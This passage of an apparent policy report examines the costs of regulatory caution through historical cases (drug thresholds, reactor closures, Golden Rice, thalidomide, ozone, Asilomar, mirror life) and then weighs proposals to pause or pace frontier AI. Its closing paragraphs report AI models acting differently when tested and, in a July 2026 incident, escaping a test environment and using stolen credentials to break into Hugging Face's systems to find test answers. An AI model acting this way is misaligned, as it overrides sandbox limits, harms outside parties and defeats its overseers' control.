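where *c*₂ is the cost of rejecting an effective drug and *c*₁ the cost of approving a useless one. The term *d* measures how far an effective drug's results stand out from chance, and it is the same quantity as Kaivanto's d′. If the two errors are equally costly, the logarithm is zero and the pass mark lies halfway between the average results of useless and effective drugs. For pancreatic cancer, *c*₂ is about ten times *c*₁, and the pass mark falls to 0.59, compared with the conventional 1.96. A useless drug would then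 pass 27.9% of the time.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

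In the published version, the best threshold is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By the working paper's estimates, the usual 2.5% is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for five. But those five, which include diabetes, breast cancer and chronic lung disease, account for about three-quarters of all the cases. Whether a critic considers the FDA too cautious or too bold can therefore depend on whether they count diseases or patients.

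The exact percentages are not very reliable. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the best threshold rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. Most experimental cancer drugs fail, so the true chance may well be below 50%, which would make the best threshold stricter. Montazerhodjat and Lo also assume that side effects do the same harm for every disease, although chemotherapy is much harder on patients than most pills. A similar calculation that includes patients' own preferences gives 3.2%, close to the convention, for a hypothetical trial of a heart-failure device.

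The direction of the result is more convincing. A regulator should accept a higher risk of approving useless drugs when patients are dying and have no alternative, and a single threshold doesn't allow that. The FDA has four programmes that speed up drugs for serious conditions, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in the programmes' published descriptions that the threshold changes. Fear of blame alone would have made the threshold too strict for nearly every disease. A threshold that is too strict for some diseases and too lax for others looks more like a convention that nobody adjusted, and the figures did come from quality control in manufacturing.

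### The AstraZeneca suspensions

In March 2021, more than a dozen European countries stopped giving AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine after reports of unusual blood clots. Denmark stopped on 11 March, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on 15 March. Three days later, the European Medicines Agency announced that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most of these countries soon resumed using it.

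The clots were a real danger. By the end of March, British authorities had recorded 79 cases and 19 deaths after about 20 million doses, or roughly one death per million doses. But Covid was then killing more than 2,000 people a day in the European Union. If Covid kills 20 people a week in a group of a million waiting for the vaccine, and the vaccine would prevent 80% of those deaths, a week's delay leads to 16 deaths that the vaccine would have prevented. Vaccinating the whole group would cause about one death from clots.

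These invented figures fit older people. Among healthy people in their twenties, Covid might kill fewer than one in a million each week, and many could soon get a different vaccine without this side effect. Several countries later restricted AstraZeneca's vaccine to older people, which avoided most of the clots without giving up most of the protection. Denmark had few infections and enough of the other vaccines, so it dropped this one in April. Delay did less harm in Denmark, so the same evidence could justify a stricter decision there than in a country with a severe outbreak.

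Officials defended the suspensions as a way to keep the public's trust. That was a reasonable hope, but in YouGov polls later that month, most people in France, Germany and Spain considered the vaccine unsafe. The reports of clots would have frightened some of them anyway, so the polls can't show how much the suspensions added. The episode partly fits the blame asymmetry, because the people with clots could be identified, unlike most of those who caught Covid while waiting for the vaccine. But the authorities also reviewed the evidence within days and reversed themselves, which fits less well. A suspension that ends so quickly does much less harm than one that continues without review.

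### Closing reactors after Fukushima

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, all of Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating. Utilities burned fossil fuels instead, and electricity became more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used the rise in prices to estimate how much less electricity people consumed and, from that, how many more died in very cold weather.

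They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. The evacuation after the accident had led to 1,232 deaths, and radiation had killed almost nobody. They concluded that stopping nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The abstract of a later version omits this comparison, though the text keeps it.

The shutdown should be judged by comparing the 1,280 deaths with the deaths that a second accident would have caused, multiplied by the chance that the shutdown prevented one. The first accident's deaths don't belong in this comparison, because closing the other reactors could not have saved its victims. The chance of preventing a second accident was probably small, but an earthquake had just shown that one plant's defences were inadequate, and nobody yet knew whether the other plants were safer. A few months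 of inspections could have been justified even if several years of closure were not. The deaths were also not an unavoidable result of closing reactors, since the government could have protected poorer households by paying part of their heating bills.

Germany's case is clearer because the closures were permanent. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed to end nuclear power by 2022. Angela Merkel's government then extended the lives of the newest reactors. After Fukushima, an estimated 250,000 people protested, and within weeks the government returned to a version of the earlier plan. It closed eight of the country's 17 reactors immediately and two more by 2017.

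In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated that the phase-out cost society €3–8 billion a year. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from the electricity system to predict what each power plant would have produced without the closures. In their 2020 working paper, they estimated that the phase-out cut nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of this, and gas and imports replaced most of the rest. Air pollution from burning more fossil fuel killed about 1,100 people a year.

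The working paper's total was higher, at $12 billion a year, and over 70% of it came from those deaths. The estimate for the deaths is uncertain. Jarvis and colleagues calculated damage of $8.7 billion a year from power plants' reported emissions, but only $4.3 billion from the readings of pollution monitors near the plants. The comparison also requires a guess about renewable energy. Germany raised its 2020 target for renewables from 30% to 35% of electricity after deciding on the closures, and if the closures caused that increase, they deserve credit for some clean power. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a separate preprint, still concludes that the closures increased emissions.

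The stopping threshold gives a rough check on the decision. Suppose a major accident would cost €500 billion. Closing the ten reactors cost €3–8 billion a year, so it was worthwhile only if together they would otherwise have had such an accident every 60 to 170 years. At that rate, the world's roughly 440 reactors would have one every one to four years, but they have had two in half a century. For the closures to be worthwhile, an accident would have to cost many times more, or German reactors would have to be far more dangerous than most. The closures also saved money on nuclear waste, but according to the working paper, even the largest estimates of the combined savings on accidents and waste are far below the cost of closing the reactors.

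Elected politicians, not a safety agency, made this decision, and 81% of German residents supported it in a 2015 survey. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people overestimate the danger of accidents and pay less attention to air pollution. The politicians had good reason to respond to voters' fears, just as an official has good reason to avoid blame. Institutions can therefore be conservative because they respond accurately to the public's bias.

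### How much regulation added to the price of reactors

Critics of nuclear regulators often claim that safety rules made reactors unaffordable. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* that American construction costs more than doubled with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity, and that later plants of the same standard design tended to cost more than the first. Indirect costs, such as engineering services and on-site supervision, accounted for 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987.

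To separate the causes, they studied the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete around a reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About 30% of the increase came from inspectors and other safety staff interfering with work on site, and about 30% from changes in design and engineering practice. Most of the rest arose because workers performed less well, which no rule had directly required. In a survey at six plants, workers blamed 27% of their unproductive time on missing materials and tools.

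Regulation probably accounts for more than the 30% attributed to interference. Designers made the steel shell five times thicker partly for safety, and Eash-Gates and colleagues could not neatly separate safety from the other reasons for such changes. The building also accounts for only 3–4% of a plant's cost, so its history may not represent the rest of the plant.

Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, modelled a whole plant. They compared a well-run American project of the 1980s, which took 72 months, with a typical one, which took 98 months and cost $1.31 billion more, including interest. They attributed 22.2% of the extra cost and 13.0% of the delay to the regulator, and 40.6% of the extra cost to designers and managers. These shares come partly from assumptions. Forsyth and colleagues assigned all the rework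 caused by incomplete designs to the regulator, and they calculated the amount of that rework as what was left after accounting for other rework.

Both studies suggest that regulation contributed substantially to rising costs but was not the main cause. Neither examines whether the rules were worth having. Some were a response to real events, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that burned through a room full of cables. The Cato Institute, which has little sympathy for regulators, accepts that such experience at least partly justifies the standards. It is more critical of rules that changed while a plant was under construction, because builders then had to redo finished work. A regulator could avoid much of that expense without lowering its standards by applying new rules only to plants not yet begun, unless the danger is urgent.

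### Golden Rice and gene-edited crops

Scientists engineered Golden Rice around 2000 to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries where people eat little but rice. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over a decade because of the delay in introducing Golden Rice.

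They also worked backwards from the delay, using a model of option value to estimate how large the government's perceived costs of approval must have been to make waiting look worthwhile. They arrived at $199 million or more a year, which they interpreted as a measure of the opponents' political power. This is an ingenious use of the method, but it assumes that the rice was ready and lacked only approval. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to be of much use, and scientists did not publish a far better one until 2005. Breeders then struggled to put the trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. Ordinary technical difficulty therefore accounts for some of the 1.4 million life-years, and that total also depends on whether families would have bought yellow rice and eaten enough of it.

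Opposition and regulation still made the work slower and more expensive. Their effect is easier to see in the Philippines, which approved Golden Rice for food in 2019 and in 2021 became the first country in the world to approve it for commercial growing. In April 2024, after farmers' groups and environmental campaigners sued, the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, citing the precautionary principle. It ordered growers and developers to stop until they had proved the rice safe and met all legal requirements. The court later declined to reconsider, and the dispute moved to the Supreme Court.

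Part of the ruling concerned the agency's own procedures, and a court may properly insist that an agency follow them. The court's demand for proof of safety is harder to defend. Food regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States had already examined the rice and raised no safety objection, and the court did not specify what further evidence would be enough. It also did not have to weigh the harm to children who would go without vitamin A in the meantime, since no individual child could show that Golden Rice would have saved their sight.

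In Europe, the main problem has been how the law defines which plants need approval. A 2001 directive requires lengthy approval for genetically modified organisms but exempts plants bred by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, because people had used those methods safely for decades. In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that newer gene editing does not qualify for the exemption. A breeder must therefore seek approval to make one chosen change, but not to make thousands of random changes with radiation or chemicals.

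A long safety record is a sound reason to trust an old method, and new methods lacked one in 2001. But the record of radiation breeding also suggests that small genetic changes are rarely dangerous, which should count in favour of similar changes made by editing. In 2023, the European Commission proposed to treat edited plants largely like conventional ones if breeders could have produced them by ordinary means. Plants with larger changes would still go through the old procedure. Negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed on a version of this in December 2025, seven years after the court's ruling. In those years, European breeders had little reason to invest in gene editing.

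### Signs that anyone can check

These cases suggest four signs of institutional conservatism that an outsider can look for in a regime's documents without guessing what officials feel, though each sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What to look for | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody counts the cost of delay | A published estimate of what waiting costs | The law forbids the agency to consider it, or the cost is trivial |
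| Requirements accumulate | The number of rules added and removed over ten years | Accidents revealed new dangers |
| No evidence would be enough | A statement, made in advance, of what would lead to approval | The objection is moral and doesn't depend on risk |
| The rule outlives its reason | The reason given at the time, and whether it still holds | The rule now serves another purpose |

The harm from delay is usually the easiest to check, and other markets can help to estimate it. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* compares the United States with countries that approved the same drugs at other times. It also considers approved drugs that American doctors prescribe for purposes the FDA has never assessed. If patients do well under the looser rules, the stricter ones are probably depriving patients of some benefit. These comparisons can mislead when doctors abroad, or those prescribing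 for unassessed purposes, choose their patients more carefully.

Requirements can do harm as they accumulate, even if each one is sensible. Suppose an agency has ten independent requirements and each wrongly stops 5% of good products. Only about 60% of good products (0.95^10) get through. An official who reviews one requirement at a time will see a 5% loss and keep the requirement. The agency therefore needs to review the requirements together from time to time and ask which still catch dangers that the others miss.

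The FDA does well on the third sign. A company knows before a trial begins what result it needs, even if the threshold is wrong for some diseases. The German phase-out does badly, because reactors had to close by a fixed date whatever inspectors found. Supporters who object to leaving radioactive waste to later generations may accept a fixed date, since no inspection would answer their objection. They should defend the closures on those grounds and accept the deaths from coal as a consequence, instead of presenting the policy as the safer choice.

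When nobody wrote down the reason for a rule, it is hard to tell whether that reason still applies. Expiry dates can help. If a rule lapses after ten years unless the agency renews it, somebody has to state the current reason for keeping it. But renewal can become a formality, and companies may use each expiry to lobby against rules that work.

Officials' fear of blame remains the underlying difficulty, and publishing estimates of the harm caused by delay would make it somewhat easier for them to approve useful technology. Montazerhodjat and Lo propose an advisory board of patients' representatives to estimate the harm from both kinds of error for each disease, with the FDA still making the decisions. The board would need other members too, because desperate patients may undervalue side effects and drug companies fund many patients' groups. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest doctors, carers, regulators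 and industry executives. An official who approved a risky drug for a fatal disease could then point to a published estimate of how many people would have died waiting for it.

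## Checking the opposite record: warnings that proved right and moratoria that ended

Fear of blame can also make an agency slow to admit a danger. The public health researchers David Ozonoff and Leslie Boden pointed out in 1987 that when an agency confirms a hazard, the public may ask why it didn't act sooner, and the affected industry may accuse it of causing hysteria. Saying nothing avoids both complaints, at least for a while. A fair check of safety regimes therefore also needs cases in which people ignored a warning, or heeded one and lost little.

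### Late lessons from early warnings

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, published the best-known collection of ignored warnings, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001. Its 14 case studies, on subjects including asbestos, benzene and the collapse of fish stocks, examine when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what regulators did about it. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned in 1898 that asbestos dust harmed workers, but Britain did not ban the last type still in use until 1999. A second volume followed in 2013 with 20 more studies. Their subjects include leaded petrol and mercury poisoning, according to the research institute IISD (2013).

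These histories show that waiting for proof can do enormous harm, but not how often it does, because the editors of the first volume included only cases in which nobody took preventive action after a warning. To fill this gap, they invited industry representatives to send examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. This is only weak evidence that such precautions are rare, since the editors themselves judged what was suitable.

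### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from just four works.

They counted a case as genuine only if an authority had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the activity did not pose that risk. To judge the evidence, they used reviews by international bodies where these existed, then national agencies, and otherwise journal articles.

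| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated the supposed risk | 11 | The measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Hair dyes and cancer |
| Removing the risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

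The American campaign against swine flu in 1976 was the most expensive of the four genuine false alarms. Twelve soldiers at a New Jersey base fell ill with a new strain, and one died. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer sign of a pandemic appeared, but the committee never properly discussed this. The flu never returned, and officials stopped the campaign after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease in roughly one person in 100,000 to 200,000.

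In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn to guard against a crop disease that then did little damage. In 1977, the government required a cancer warning on saccharin after the sweetener caused tumours in rats, by a mechanism that doesn't seem to operate in people. The FDA approved no new uses of food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation, from the late 1960s until the early 1980s, although the method is safe for consumers. Of the four cases, only irradiation resembles a mistaken stop. The corn and flu programmes took too much action, and saccharin stayed on sale.

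Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced is broader than their evidence supports. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to the paper on which their chapter builds, Cox (2007) objects that they labelled many uncertain risks as real. For example, they treated assumptions about how much contaminated soil children might swallow as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

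The definition of a false alarm also excludes most of what critics of regulation complain about. A rule that does ten times as much harm as it prevents doesn't count if the original risk existed. Closing nuclear plants could never count, however many people died from coal smoke, because reactors can have accidents. Cases with disputed evidence don't count either. There are 32 of these, including genetically modified organisms. If half of those risks turned out not to exist, and authorities had regulated them, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 20.

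Even a perfect count of false alarms would not show whether regulators are too cautious. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) explains why the body so often responds to dangers that aren't there. Vomiting does little harm, while failing to vomit up a poison may be fatal, so a well-adjusted system produces many false alarms. Similarly, under the 9.1% stopping threshold in the earlier example, a regulator is right to stop every technology with a 10% risk, even though nine out of ten of those decisions would later look like mistakes. Regulators with almost no false alarms would probably be acting too late. But Nesse's argument is about responses that do little harm, so a halt with serious downsides needs a higher probability of harm to justify it.

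### Thalidomide

In September 1960, the drug company William S. Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as a sedative. The law then allowed it to start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety data inadequate and sent the application back each time Merrell submitted it. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for months, and she later asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. That November, the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but only about 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given samples to doctors.

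Kelsey didn't foresee the birth defects, but she asked questions that the company could have answered with better studies. While the company failed to answer, evidence of the defects came from families in countries that had already approved the drug. If every country had waited, researchers would have had to find the danger another way, such as by testing the drug on pregnant animals.

Waiting did little harm because doctors had other sedatives. The same persistence over a new treatment for a fatal disease could have killed people, so the case supports asking for data more than slow reviews. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in 1962, but an official who approved a good drug a year early would be unlikely to receive one.

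### Ozone

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. When they signed, researchers had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole, though they did so within months.

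The protocol suited this uncertainty because governments had to review its limits at least every four years. As the evidence grew stronger, they agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline to 1996. If the evidence had weakened, governments could have relaxed the limits at the same reviews.

Alternatives to CFCs made agreement much easier. Manufacturers of spray cans could switch to other propellants immediately. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators took longer, but chemists already knew of promising compounds, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could hope to sell them. One group of replacements turned out to warm the climate strongly, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

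The best evidence that the treaty prevented a disaster comes from simulations. Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues estimated in 2009 that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have gone by 2065 if CFC production had kept growing. Without such work, the treaty's success would make the original warning look unfounded. Ozone destruction is one of the 88 alleged false alarms, taken from a book published in 1994, but Hansen and Tickner list it as a real risk.

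### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that a laboratory bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Most other recombinant DNA work could continue.

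The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar in California in February 1975. About 150 people, mostly scientists, replaced the moratorium with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones required sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They agreed to keep postponing a few of the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into detailed guidelines in 1976.

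Researchers then tested the fear directly, and experiments reported in 1979 found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus hardly ever infected mice. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages and by the early 1980s had exempted most experiments. The guidelines remain in force, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biological hazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk research.

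When the moratorium began in 1974, nobody had evidence that the feared infections would not occur. James Watson, who signed the letter, later called the moratorium a mistake, after none had appeared. The halt delayed a small set of experiments for about seven months, and bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978. The stricter rules of the next few years probably slowed research more than the moratorium did, which is a reason to judge a halt together with whatever replaces it. Asilomar's organisers left weapons and ethics off the agenda, so its success was limited to laboratory safety.

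### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists have recently called for a halt to the creation of mirror bacteria, which don't yet exist. Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same set. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite set. In December 2024, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024), 38 researchers warned that such bacteria could escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked.

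Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, puts the possible creation of mirror life 10 to 30 years away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate that creating it would cost about half a billion dollars. Biologists have already made mirror DNA and some mirror enzymes. These molecules could be useful as drugs because, according to BBC Science Focus, mirror proteins seem to last longer in the body.

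At a second Asilomar meeting in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement, quoted by Think Global Health, that opposes creating mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". This is close to the prohibition version of the precautionary principle, which would be ruinous as a general rule but is easier to defend here. If stopping gives up 1 unit of benefit to prevent a possible loss of 1,000, a 0.1% risk of that loss is enough to justify it. The benefit of whole mirror organisms seems small, since researchers can make useful mirror molecules without them, and the signers knew of no scientist aiming to create one.

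Not everyone accepts the warning. The immunologist Perrin, quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), said the scientists' report lacked a deeper discussion of how the immune system might respond and of the many drugs that could help. Researchers can study both with mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, so they can still learn during the halt whether it is necessary.

Governments have done less than the signers want. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The policy doesn't ban privately funded work, and according to its text, stopping all the research it classes as too dangerous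 would take legislation. But institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must look for such work in their own laboratories and report it to their main federal funder every year. In September, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that no government had yet banned mirror-life research by law. For the medium term, Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders not to create mirror bacteria, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

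The American policy also shows how a narrow halt can become part of a broad one. It covers seven kinds of research on dangerous microbes, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a microbiologists' society that expects it to hinder work on infectious diseases. The society may be right about research on existing microbes, but that is not a reason to fund work on mirror bacteria.

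### What the historical cases leave out

When people stop a technology, they can't see the harm or good it would have done unless someone else goes ahead with it. Germany allowed thalidomide, so its experience shows the harm Frances Kelsey prevented by refusing to approve the drug in the United States. The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals was worldwide, so scientists had to use computer models to estimate what would have happened without it. A worldwide halt to frontier AI would also leave no comparison, and both sides could claim afterwards that events had proved them right.

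People also choose their examples after they know how each story ended. Someone who favours precaution mentions asbestos and thalidomide, while an opponent mentions Golden Rice and the German reactors, and all of these stories can be accurate. A fairer sample would follow a rule that ignores the outcome, such as including every case in a given period where a group of scientists publicly asked others to stop work on a technology. Without such a sample, a reader can ask how an author found the cases and which ones they left out.

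Even a fair sample of cases would give only a starting estimate for AI, because AI differs from a sedative. The cases are more useful for studying how halts work. A short halt with a narrow purpose does limited harm even if the fear behind it proves unfounded, and several features help keep it short.

### What keeps a halt short

It helps to have a specific question that research can answer. Berg's group worried that altered bacteria might spread disease, and others could test this in mice. Some questions about AI are similar, such as whether a model helps an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Whether people could control a system much more capable than themselves is a far broader question with no agreed test. AI is also harder to test because a model may behave differently when it can detect a test, which was not a concern with bacteria.

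Halts also need a date or condition for ending. The 1974 letter tied the moratorium to a meeting, whereas the Philippine court that stopped Golden Rice didn't specify what proof would satisfy it. A government could write an end date into an AI law, but a date alone is risky because it may arrive before the question is answered, and a condition alone may never be met. Regular reviews like those in the ozone treaty are a reasonable compromise, since governments must re-examine the evidence without being committed to a result.

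Stopping a technology does less harm and meets less resistance when there are alternatives. During an AI pause, people could keep using existing models and build specialised systems for tasks such as drug design. These would replace some of what more capable general models might offer, but nobody knows how much. AI developers would be in a worse position than DuPont, which could sell the replacement for the product it gave up.

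A halt is also easier to arrange when few actors have to agree. In 1974, fairly few laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments, and many depended on the same public funders. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. Frontier AI is similar at present, because few companies can afford the computing power needed to train the most capable models. But these companies are in rival countries and stand to lose far more than a few months of publications. Their number will also grow if the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling, which favours an early halt over a late one.

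Even a few actors have to be able to check on one another. In 2018, scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of a banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Training an AI model leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. Large data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders can't tell from their size or electricity use whether they are training a forbidden model or serving customers with a permitted one.

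## Judging proposals to pause or pace frontier AI

Earlier halts were short when they were meant to answer a specific question and had a condition for ending. Proposals to halt or slow frontier AI differ on both points, and on how much they would stop.

### What each proposal would stop

The 2023 open letter asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, supported it, but according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Elon Musk was the only AI company leader who did. The large developers did not pause. The letter set a minimum length but no maximum, so even this modest proposal could have become a long halt.

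In October 2025, the nonprofit behind that letter, the Future of Life Institute, published a stricter statement. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include five Nobel laureates and two employees of OpenAI and Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The ban would not apply to today's models. But the statement doesn't say how to measure either condition, so an opponent of superintelligence could always argue that the consensus is not yet broad enough.

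Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, so they want governments to enforce a halt by treaty. Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, produced the draft agreement mentioned earlier. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the scale of training, restricts dangerous research and verifies that members comply. People could keep using current, safe applications. The halt would have no set end date and would last until development no longer risked catastrophe.

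"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, asks for much less. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed it by the end of that day, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories warn that companies may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing progress later. They don't ask anyone to slow down now. In Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who spoke to many of them, says they don't want a pause. By a rough count in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The letter therefore can't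 show what most employees think, though many senior scientists are evidently worried.

US Senator Bernie Sanders went further in a letter on 10 August to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Sanders, 2026). He quoted each company's earlier promise to stop under certain conditions and demanded that all three pause now, but didn't say what would let them resume. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that does set a condition for resuming. According to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Congress could prolong that pause for years by failing to fund the agency.

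AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers the American government four options:

1. Impose a temporary pause, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers.
2. Set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish.
3. Let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
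4. Cap the risk each company may create, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, and have outside assessors enforce the cap.

The publication requirement in the second option discourages cheating. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, but a company would have little reason to disguise capability work as safety research if it had to share the results with its rivals. The risk cap targets the danger itself, but assessors would have to estimate a risk nobody has measured while companies pressed them for low numbers. Even 1% a month is an enormous risk; American aviation rules allow one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

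The group would start pacing aggressively at about the point where companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to start today.

Anthropic's chief executive now supports pacing too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow capability growth so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how people build it. In terms of the stopping threshold, *p* can fall, and that alone can make a delay spent on safety work worthwhile.

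Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland therefore wants an immediate pause, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Both want slower progress, and much of their disagreement is about how quickly safety research can succeed.

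Few of the people who propose slowing frontier AI can be attached to the status quo, because the slower paths they recommend would still bring great change. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says most signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario of what the group thinks should happen, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with that delay, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

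### Whether the fear has evidence behind it

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, finds three claims in the employees' letter: companies are close to automating AI research, automation would be dangerous, and building the means to slow down is a good response. The first claim has the best evidence. The length of the software tasks that models can complete has doubled roughly every seven months. In a study of an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given similar time improved it by 23%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, forecasts that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

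It is less clear that automation is already speeding up progress as a whole. Anthropic's tests suggest that capabilities have grown faster since its Mythos models, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no acceleration as of August 2026.

The danger became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. Anthropic and Meta then found that their models had also entered outside systems, and the UK AI Security Institute reported a similar incident.

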